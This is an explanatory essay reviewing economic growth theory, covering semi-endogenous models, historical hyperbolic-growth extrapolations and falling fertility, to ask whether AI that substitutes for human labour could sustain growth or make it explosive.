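# Can AI sustain or explosively accelerate economic growth? The case made in the growth literature

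## Why does long-run growth depend on the number of people?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) notes that output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a pace that doubles living standards every 35 years. Most growth theorists trace long-run growth to new ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the United States puts 23 times as much effort into finding new ideas as it did in the 1930s, so it is puzzling that growth has not sped up.

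Semi-endogenous growth theory is the central explanation in the literature on AI and growth. In this theory, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady growth requires more and more researchers and, eventually, more and more people. Population growth is slowing, which raises the question of whether machines could replace people in research or the rest of their work, and whether growth would then merely continue or become much faster than any on record.

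Five works have done most to frame the question of whether AI can sustain or accelerate growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, mainly to suggest a research agenda. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gathers scattered models into one framework, partly for technically trained readers outside economics. Trammell and Korinek issued a shorter version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2023, revised it in September 2025, and published the survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave it reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. A 2022 review by Charles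 Jones, a co-author of the 2019 chapter, covers the past and future of growth from the semi-endogenous standpoint, with AI as one force among several. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Erdil and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, sets three arguments for a tenfold acceleration against nine objections and tries to quantify each.

### Machines, workers and ideas

Growth models combine a few inputs to get output, Y. Capital, K, covers machines, buildings and equipment. Labour, L, is the number of workers, and technology, A, is the stock of ideas about how to make things. A standard way to combine them is

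Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

where α, roughly one third today, measures how strongly output responds to capital.

Investment adds to K, and a larger K adds to Y, but diminishing returns prevent investment alone from keeping an economy growing for ever. With α at one third, doubling the machines while workers and technology stay the same raises output by only 26 percent, and the next 26 percent takes twice as many new machines. Davidson describes the limit as the point where workers already have their hands full with the machines they have, so one more adds very little. Machines also wear out, and as the stock grows, replacing them eventually absorbs all the investment.

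Ideas are different because they are nonrival, which means one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this point in 1990 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2018. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* but on the *total* stock of ideas.

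If a firm builds an exact copy of a factory, with identical machines and workers, output doubles without any new invention, because the copy uses the same designs. So doubling K and L doubles Y. If A doubles as well, Y more than doubles, rising about 3.2-fold in the equation above with α at one third. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It means a larger population can be richer, because more people find more ideas and each person can use all of them.

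### The growth formula

In the model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, the growth rate of technology, g_A, depends on the number of researchers, R, and on how far technology has already come:

g_A = θ A^(−β) R^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can produce.

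Past discoveries can still help researchers when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, the same number of researchers adds more to A in absolute terms when A is larger, but the percentage growth rate is lower. If β is above 1, the absolute additions also shrink as A grows.

Now suppose that technology grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology, while R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, g_R. The two movements cancel only if

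β g_A = λ g_R

If a fixed share of the population works in research, researchers multiply at the rate of population growth, n. Hence

g_A = λn/β

Income per person grows at the same rate as technology, because capital grows in step with A L. (Some authors put A in front of the whole expression, Y = A K^α L^(1−α). Capital accumulation then amplifies each improvement, and incomes grow at g_A/(1−α), which is 1.5 times as fast as technology when α is one third.) Technology growth also tends toward λn/β. When it is above that rate, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing number of researchers can offset, and growth slows. When it is below that rate, growth picks up.

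If population grows by 1 percent a year and λ/β is one third, technology grows by a third of a percent a year, well below 2 percent. Incomes growing at that rate take about 210 years to double.

Part of the gap comes from the share of people who do research, which the formula omits. With λ at 1, doubling that share doubles growth at once, but the extra growth fades as A rises. In this example, half of it is gone after about 40 years, according to a half-life formula that Jones derives. Income stays permanently higher than it would have been, but grows at the old rate. Such transitions are slow enough to dominate a century of data, and Jones thinks they have. He attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to more schooling, less misallocation of people and resources, and a rise in the share of the population doing research, which cannot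 continue forever.

The n in the formula refers to all the countries whose researchers add to the shared stock of ideas. As Jones points out, Luxembourg's growth does not depend only on ideas from Luxembourg.

### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

The size of the effect depends on the ratio λ/β. The usual source for this ratio is Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), who studied research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. For the US economy as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. To count researchers, they divided spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college.

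If β were zero, this ratio would stay constant. In the 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues found that it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or by about 5 percent a year. Rising research effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower productivity growth for the remaining factor of less than 2. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

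Dividing the 5.3 percent annual fall in research productivity by technology's growth of roughly 1.5 percent a year gives a β of about 3.4 if λ is 1. Jones's review puts β at about 3, and Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be 0.32, which is why "one third" recurs throughout this literature. The table gives the 2017 estimates for the economy and for narrower fields, with two versions of the calculation for each crop. The last column is 1 divided by β.

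| Field | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β (if λ = 1) | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
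| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.4 or undefined |
| Listed firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips are unusual because their research productivity fell quickly even though diminishing returns were mild. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, which the industry did about every two years (Moore's law), came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 7 percent a year, faster than in the economy at large, but chip density grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of only 0.2. Productivity fell quickly because the number of researchers grew so much. Corn breeding, by contrast, shows steep diminishing returns. This variation matters for AI because extra research may yield far more in the fields that improve computing than in the average field.

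Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give several reasons for caution about the figure of one third. Nobody observes the right measure of research input. Chip makers, for instance, may owe some of their progress to discoveries in other industries, which would make their own researchers look more productive than they were. Often, no available measure of research effort fits the productivity data significantly better than assuming that research has no effect at all (λ = 0). The economy-wide ratio may also be too low. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average ability among researchers fell as the profession expanded. Correcting for this, Ekerdt and Wu get three fifths. In the worked example, that would raise growth from 0.33 to 0.6 percent a year, still well short of 2 percent.

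*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, May 2026) poses a more basic challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of finding ideas from productivity growth, which can be slow for other reasons. The 2026 paper uses patents to observe ideas more directly, linking patent grants to census records for every US firm with employees. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm raised its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken. After accounting for patents, the growth that firms had in common declined.

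If regulation or weaker competition caused that decline, the usual estimates wrongly attribute it to technology, and the true β is smaller. But Fort and colleagues also allow that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, which in the aggregate would look much like ideas getting harder to find. Patents also cover only some ideas. The study is a good reason to distrust a precise β, but a weaker reason to think β is zero, since a given amount of research still goes with much less growth than in the 1930s.

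### The rival view and the knife-edge

Romer's 1990 model corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1, so g_A = θR. A fixed population can then sustain constant growth indefinitely, and a larger research sector permanently raises the growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which takes the semi-endogenous side, calls this implication a strong scale effect. The 23-fold rise in research seems to refute it.

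In the late 1990s, several economists proposed theories in which growth could stay constant with a fixed population. They argued that a growing economy makes more kinds of product and its researchers spread out over them, so research *per product*, and therefore growth, could stay constant even as total research rises sharply. Bloom and colleagues studied individual crops, chips and firms largely to test this argument, and most of their evidence went against it. Research productivity also fell within product lines, and in more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. They concede that all the additional research might have gone into improving existing products while the effort to create new ones stayed constant, but they know of no model in which this would happen with a growing population. Trammell and Korinek still discuss such theories at length because some of the forces in them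 would also restrain growth if machines did the research.

Romer's result also faces a theoretical objection, because it requires β to be *exactly* zero and nothing in the theory explains why it should be. If population is fixed and technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, growth slowly fades toward zero with β at 0.1, but with β at −0.1 it accelerates and the equation reaches infinity after 500 years. According to Davidson, Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some exact condition of this kind. Pietro Peretto built a model in 2020 that needs no such condition. In it, new firms enter at just the rate that dilutes research enough to keep growth constant. Davidson finds the model's implications hard to believe, including that the number of firms must grow faster than the population and that banning new firms would send output to infinity in finite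 time.

Relying on better researchers instead of more researchers runs into the same difficulty. Twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive, but the gain comes only once, because the next generation with twenty years of schooling is no better. For quality to grow without end, a child whose parents have twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

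The semi-endogenous model also depends on an exact condition, that population grows by a constant percentage. Jones replies first that population growth is a historical fact, so one can take it as given and ask what follows. He also argues that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so percentage growth is natural for populations in a way that it is not for ideas or machines. This second argument explains how population can grow exponentially but does not show that it will. Davidson accepts the model for the recent past, giving a probability of about 75 percent that population growth ultimately explains the exponential growth of incomes. He doubts that its assumption will hold for the rest of this century, because the United Nations projects that population growth will slow markedly.

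### What could make growth accelerate

Davidson, following the growth literature, calls an input *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest part of what they produce in building more. Technology is too, when output funds research. Human populations were accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children. This stopped in the richer countries in the late nineteenth century, and higher incomes have since been associated with smaller families. If doubling every accumulable input more than doubles output, growth can accelerate, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly. A machine that could do a person's job would in effect make labour accumulable again, and the case for AI-driven growth depends on that possibility.

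How much such a machine would matter depends on how well it can replace people. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is zero for left and right shoes, because people buy equal numbers of each whatever their relative price, and very high for two brands of the same petrol. The equations mostly use a related number, ρ (rho), equal to (σ − 1)/σ. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements and each is needed; when it is above zero, they are gross substitutes and one can take the other's place.

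A small calculation brings out the difference. Let output be

Y = [½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and start with one unit each of capital and labour. Now multiply capital by 100 and leave labour alone. With σ at 0.5 (ρ = −1), output barely doubles, and no amount of further capital would take it past 2. With σ at 1 (ρ = 0), the borderline case known as Cobb-Douglas, to which the production function given earlier belongs, output rises tenfold. With σ at 2 (ρ = 0.5) it rises about thirtyfold and has no ceiling. Trammell and Korinek put capital and labour today at an elasticity of 1 or less, so that labour still limits what capital can do.

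Growth itself can take several shapes. *Exponential* growth has a constant percentage rate, and output doubles at regular intervals. Beyond it, Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "growth explosion". In their Type I the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In Type II output reaches infinity at a finite date. The second is *hyperbolic* growth, and it arises when output feeds back on itself more than proportionally:

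dY/dt = c Y^(1+ε), with c and ε above zero

If ε = 1 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings take 50 years in total. No economy will produce an infinite quantity of anything, so the equation must stop describing the economy before then. It is useful for the earlier years, when growth speeds up sharply and the model may still hold.

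Forecasters need a measurable threshold for *explosive growth*. Davidson sets it at growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. He drew on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but require output in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its *highest* previous level, which rules out a mere rebound from a disaster. At 30 percent a year the world economy doubles in about 2.6 years, against 23 years at 3 percent, and after a decade it is nearly 14 times as large. The threshold depends on how fast the economy grows, not on whether growth is accelerating. An economy that grew by a constant 31 percent a year would qualify, though its growth is only exponential, while one that accelerated from 3 percent to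 10 percent would not.

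## Why did growth speed up for thousands of years and then stop speeding up?

In the estimates that Davidson uses, the growth rate of world output has already risen tenfold twice. It first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Output doubles in about 2,300 years at the lowest of these rates and in about 23 years at the highest. The first rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Then the acceleration stopped. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900, and world output has grown more slowly since 1970 than in the decades just before.

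Davidson's historical argument is that a single feedback loop explains both the acceleration and its end, and that AI could restart it.

### More people, more ideas

In the loop, new ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people find more ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple model of it. Output depends on technology, people and land:

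Y = A L^(1−ν) N^ν

Here N is the fixed amount of land, and ν (nu) measures how much output depends on it. Because land is limited, adding people lowers output per person. Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income. If ν is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

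In the simplest version everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and ideas do not get harder to find, so g_A = θL. Combining the two assumptions gives the growth rate of population:

g_L = (θ/ν) L

If ideas don't get harder to find, a population twice as large finds them twice as fast and so grows twice as fast, which is hyperbolic growth. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow only exponentially. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of population, g_L, is proportional to L^(λ−βν), where L is population, so growth still accelerates as long as λ is greater than βν.

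Kremer's population estimates rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Over the whole series, which starts a million years ago, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer also considered whether technological progress might speed up as technology advances, regardless of population. To match the population record, technology's growth rate would have to rise eightfold with each doubling of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

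Kremer's other test compares regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years after the seas rose at the end of the last Ice Age. According to Davidson, the technology levels of five such regions in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. In a passage quoted in *More people, more ideas*, Kremer writes that Tasmania lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower, fire-making and bone needles, and that the last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

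Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. But Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which could account for part of the ranking. Kremer also inferred the initial populations from land area, so the test cannot separate the effect of more people from other advantages of a large territory.

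### The curve that reaches infinity in 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output. Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, included random shocks in the model because an epidemic or a change of climate can set an economy back for centuries. The shocks occur at every moment and affect all later growth. Apart from them and a small allowance for depreciation, output follows the hyperbolic equation given earlier, dY/dt = c Y^(1+ε).

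Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman put ε at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by almost half each time output doubles. Most historical figures fall close to the middle of the model's predicted range. Projected forward from 2019, the model gives infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Davidson used the model to estimate the first year of growth above 30 percent, with a median of 2043 and an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

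Roodman does not expect infinite output, but one of his interpretations is that output may still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI. Another is that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. When he added natural resources to a related model and let economic activity deplete them, output shot upward and then collapsed to zero.

An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. World population is only about 8 billion, and its growth has slowed since peaking at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s.

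### Why the acceleration ended

Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to get smaller. This shift, called the *demographic transition*, later spread to most of the world. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One common explanation is that higher wages make parents' time more valuable and better technology raises the return to education, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, so labour stopped being what Davidson calls "accumulable".

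In a fuller version of Kremer's model, the feedback loop itself produces the transition. Population growth rises with income up to a point and falls beyond it. As population increases, technology improves faster, until even rapid population growth cannot absorb all the gains and income per person rises. Income eventually passes the level at which population growth is highest, and population growth then slows. If it settles at a steady positive rate n, technology growth settles at λn/β, the semi-endogenous result.

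A rival explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks this is less likely, though he regards the cause as uncertain. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if more output had still led to more people, even with returns to research diminishing as steeply as Bloom and colleagues estimate. And once more output stopped leading to more people, the acceleration would have ended even if returns had diminished much less steeply.

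The first reason depends on how much land matters. If λ is 1 and ν is one tenth, Kremer's condition allows acceleration for any β below 10. Roodman's model also gives natural resources a weight of one tenth and has the same limit. He estimates β at 4 when research is measured by spending. This supports Davidson for a modern economy, where land matters little. If ν is one third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate for land, the limit falls to 3, close to the modern estimate of β. The loop would then barely have accelerated growth in a farming economy, if at all. Kremer avoids the problem because his calibration implies a β of only 0.6. Nobody knows which value applied in ancient times, so the loop may explain less of the early acceleration than the simple model suggests.

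Human biology also limits the loop. If population had kept growing at its peak rate of 2 percent a year, and λ/β were one third, technology growth would eventually have settled at two thirds of a percent a year. Falling fertility was therefore not strictly necessary to end the acceleration, because even large families cannot make population growth rise without limit. Davidson's claim that growth would have kept accelerating holds only if the workforce could expand as fast as output allowed, which might be possible for machines but is not for humans.

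### AI as a new source of labour

Davidson imagines AI robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. Total labour would then be the number of people plus robots, and investing output in more robots would increase it. More ideas lead to more output, more output to more robots, and more robots to more ideas. Since more output could again produce more labour, Davidson expects by default that growth would accelerate as it did before 1880.

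The new loop could be stronger than the old one because a factory can make machines much faster than the two decades or so a child takes to become a worker, and because greater wealth need not reduce the number of machines as it reduced the number of children. But in the old loop, people could already do every kind of work, including invention, and population grew without anyone planning to expand the supply of ideas. Robots would have the same effect only if they could do nearly all of that work and their owners kept investing in more of them. If AI replaced people in only some jobs, the slow-growing human population would still limit growth.

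The analogy also assumes that the loop of people and ideas really did drive the historical acceleration.

### A steady acceleration or a few jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth sped up for thousands of years. He examined several data sets on growth before the modern era, including recent archaeological evidence, and found very little support for the claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The more reliable data were, if anything, weak evidence against a long acceleration. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation in early growth.

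The alternative view is that growth rose in one or two steps. It may have increased once with the spread of farming and again over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration in between. Davidson describes a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott that produces such a step. In their model, technology improves for reasons outside the model, while the fixed supply of land holds the economy back. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to adopt methods that need less land, and growth jumps.

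Poor data make it hard to choose between the two views. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all the estimates, with the largest changes to the oldest, and the median date of infinite output moved only from 2047 to 2043 or 2050. This test does little to show whether growth rose gradually, because any curve of this type will predict an explosion if growth was much slower in the distant past than it is today. Removing old data changes the forecast more. Davidson found that the model still puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50 percent when the data start in 1300, but not when they start in 1600.

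Roodman's own results give some support to the step view. After fitting the model to data up to 1700, he found that output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, with a p-value of about 0.1. Output kept climbing relative to the model's predictions through 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen steadily behind them. If random shocks alone explained the gaps between actual and predicted output, the gaps should not run in the same direction for a century at a time. In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past.

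Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended the gradual view in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. But the growth rate kept rising after 1500, when the data are much better, and Christiano argued that a series of constant growth rates with sudden jumps between them fits this period badly and needs more parameters than a single curve. A single slow step lasting several centuries, which is closer to Garfinkel's proposal, would fit the modern data better. The data since 1500 therefore show that growth accelerated for centuries, but not whether it had been accelerating for thousands of years before that.

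If the step view is right, the analogy with AI is weaker, but growth could still accelerate again. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson, whom Roodman cites, described history as a sequence of growth periods, each much faster than the last. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps, Hanson suggested that output in the next period could double in days or weeks. This forecast is very uncertain because it rests on so few jumps. Unlike the loop of people and ideas, it also gives no reason to think that AI in particular would cause the next jump.

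### Is 30 percent too far outside experience?

World output has never grown at close to 30 percent a year. Even China, which could copy technology from richer countries, averaged 9.5 percent from 1979 to 2018. This record is evidence against explosive growth, but it may not be enough to rule it out.

Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before. Someone using it in 1750, when world growth had never exceeded about 0.3 percent, would have ruled out the 3 percent growth of the twentieth century. An observer in 5000 BCE could have ruled out 0.3 percent. The 5000 BCE example relies on the doubtful data, but the 1750 example is sound and is enough to refute the claim that growth can never go far beyond its past range.

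It is weaker evidence that growth could reach 30 percent by 2100. Davidson concedes that this would be the fastest tenfold increase in the growth rate on record, since the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent took more than 150 years. He answers that each tenfold increase has taken less time than the one before, so the next could be quicker. But that pattern had already stopped when he wrote, after 120 years of roughly constant growth in the leading economies. Roodman's model implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 7 percent a year by 2020, roughly twice the actual rate.

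Davidson therefore built a variant that ties future growth more closely to recent growth. Its median date for growth above 30 percent is 2082 instead of 2043, and its 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870. With a range that wide, the historical record alone is weak evidence about whether explosive growth will come this century.

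## What happens to growth if the population stops growing?

Semi-endogenous theory gives a firmer basis for prediction than the historical record, at least for growth without AI. If people remain the only researchers, technology can grow only about a third as fast as the population in the long run. US incomes have grown much faster than that since 1950. Jones explains the difference with *growth accounting*, which divides past growth among its sources.

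### Where the 2 percent came from

In this accounting, income per person depends on the stock of ideas, how well the economy allocates people and resources, workers' schooling, the share of the population in work, and the amount of capital per unit of output. Jones multiplies these factors, so their growth rates add together. Capital grew as fast as output, so capital per unit of output contributed nothing to growth. The stock of ideas grew partly because the population grew and partly because a larger share of it went into research.

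| Source of growth in US income per person since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Americans' average schooling rose by a little under one year per decade during the twentieth century. An extra year raises a worker's productivity by at least 5 percent, so the increase in schooling added about half a percent a year to productivity. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent as more women took paid jobs.

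The figure for allocation is much less certain. It comes from a study that found that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do the work they were best at. Jones also cites a contrary study, which found that US manufacturers allocated resources less efficiently over time, though measurement error may account for two thirds or more of that decline.

After these subtractions, new ideas account for 1 percentage point. To divide that point between population growth and a rising research share, Jones assumes that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. Population growth then contributes a third of a point, and the research share must have grown by 2 percent a year to account for the rest. If λ/β is three fifths instead, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, population growth contributes 0.6 points and the rising research share 0.4. Even then,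 1.4 of the 2 points came from sources other than population growth.

### Why most of these gains must end

Every factor in the table except population growth raises income only while that factor is rising. Schooling cannot take up more than a whole lifetime, and the shares of people in work and in research cannot exceed 100 percent. Allocation cannot improve further once every worker and machine is in its best use. When these gains run out, income growth falls to the 0.3 percent a year that comes from population growth.

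The gains from schooling and research need not run out together. Schooling has already levelled off. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years and those born in the 1970s nearly 14, but people born later seem to be getting slightly less. The share of people doing research can grow much further. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or roughly 0.13 percent. If that share kept growing by 2 percent a year, it would take about a century to reach 1 percent. Jones accepts that the favourable trends could last another 50 or 100 years.

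There are also signs that the number of researchers is growing more slowly. In the US it grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If the lower rates were permanent, long-run economic growth would also fall by roughly a third. With China and Russia included, the rate barely fell, from 3.2 percent a year in 1991–2003 to 3.0 percent. But nobody knows how much of China's research produces ideas that are new to the world and how much helps China catch up.

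Jones also warns that the accounting may mismeasure learning. If young people used to learn on the job what they now learn in school, total learning rose by less than the schooling figures suggest, so less of past growth came from increases in learning, which must eventually end.

### A ceiling on technology

The remaining 0.3 percent depends on the population growing by 1 percent a year forever. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population shrinks instead.

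Suppose that the population, and with it the number of researchers, falls at a constant rate η (eta). Let g be today's rate of technical progress, and measure technology relative to its present level, so that A starts at 1. The equation for ideas becomes

(dA/dt)/A = g A^(−β) e^(−ληt)

Progress now slows for two reasons: ideas get harder to find as A rises, and there are fewer people to look for them. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up progress from today to date t gives

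A^β = 1 + (βg/(λη)) (1 − e^(−ληt))

As time passes, the last term shrinks to zero and technology approaches a ceiling:

A* = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

In this formula from Jones's paper, the bracket equals 4 when λ = 1, β = 3 and both g and η are 1 percent. Its cube root is 1.59, so technology can never improve by more than another 59 percent. Income per person rises by the same proportion in this model. An economy growing at 2 percent a year gains as much in 23 years.

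A shrinking population puts a ceiling on technology because the amount of research still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all their future work adds up to what today's researchers would do in 100 years. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, a century of research at today's pace would multiply technology by only about 2.7. The ceiling therefore exists even in Romer's theory, in which a constant population can sustain growth indefinitely. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet" result after a 2019 book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

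The height of the ceiling depends on how fast the population falls and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table applies the formula with g at 1 percent.

| Assumptions | Total gain, population falling 1% a year | Years to reach half of it | Total gain, population falling 0.5% a year | Years to reach half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3 | 59% | 49 | 91% | 85 |
| λ = ¾, β = 2 | 91% | 73 | 152% | 133 |
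| λ = 1, β = 0 (Romer) | 172% | 97 | 639% | about 250 |

For a population decline of 1 percent a year, Jones gives gains of 60 to 90 percent, or 170 percent in Romer's case, which match the table. The half-lives that the paper pairs with these gains, 85 to 133 years and about 250 years, are for a slower decline of half a percent a year. At 1 percent a year, the economy gets halfway to its ceiling considerably sooner.

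Technology has no such ceiling if the population merely stops growing. With λ at 1, β at 3 and initial progress of 1 percent a year, a constant number of researchers improves technology by 59 percent in the first century, as much as the shrinking population can ever achieve. Technology is then still growing, but by only a quarter of a percent a year. Growth keeps slowing but never stops, so in the very long run it matters a great deal whether families average slightly more or slightly fewer than two children.

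These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not a forecast. A population that shrank by 1 percent a year for 300 years would be a twentieth of its original size, and fertility could easily change in that time. For example, Jones mentions that groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, could become a growing share of the population. The example also keeps the share of people in research constant, although that share could rise.

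A smaller population could also inherit more machines per person, but this effect is unlikely to sustain growth. Machines wear out, so capital per worker keeps rising for this reason only if the population falls faster than capital depreciates. Jones puts depreciation at 3 to 5 percent a year or more and population decline at perhaps 1 percent or less.

Governments could try to raise fertility. Jones also built a version of the model in which people choose how many children to have. In it, population and living standards can both keep growing if society adopts the best policy early enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

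### When will the population peak?

In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN Population Division expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. These projections were still current in autumn 2026. The division estimates an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which are home to 28 percent of the world's people.

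On this path, population grows by an average of less than 0.4 percent a year until the peak. With λ/β at one third, that would sustain income growth of about 0.1 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent in Jones's accounting.

Newer research suggests an earlier peak. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) describes a paper in which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility has fallen to roughly the level that keeps a population constant, and has probably just dropped below it. They put that level at about 2.2 births per woman, rather than the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. They project that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the peak in the UN's projection.

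They base this partly on recent births, which fell 9.3 percent short of UN projections in 37 countries. That is good evidence that the UN's projections were too high for those countries, but weaker evidence for the rest of the world. They also estimated separate fertility trends for 236 countries and territories. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of these trends point down and none is levelling off. The decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, where forecasters had expected higher birth rates to keep the world average up.

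Fertility in the leading research countries is well below replacement. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?* uses UN projections to put 2025 fertility at 1.5 to 1.6 births per woman in the United States, Britain and France, about 1 in China and 0.8 in South Korea. The population of the European Union will peak in 2029, according to a forecast in CNA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline* (2026). Spending on marriage and parenthood incentives has not reversed the trend in Singapore, where fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. The government set aside close to 7 billion Singapore dollars for these incentives in the 2026 financial year.

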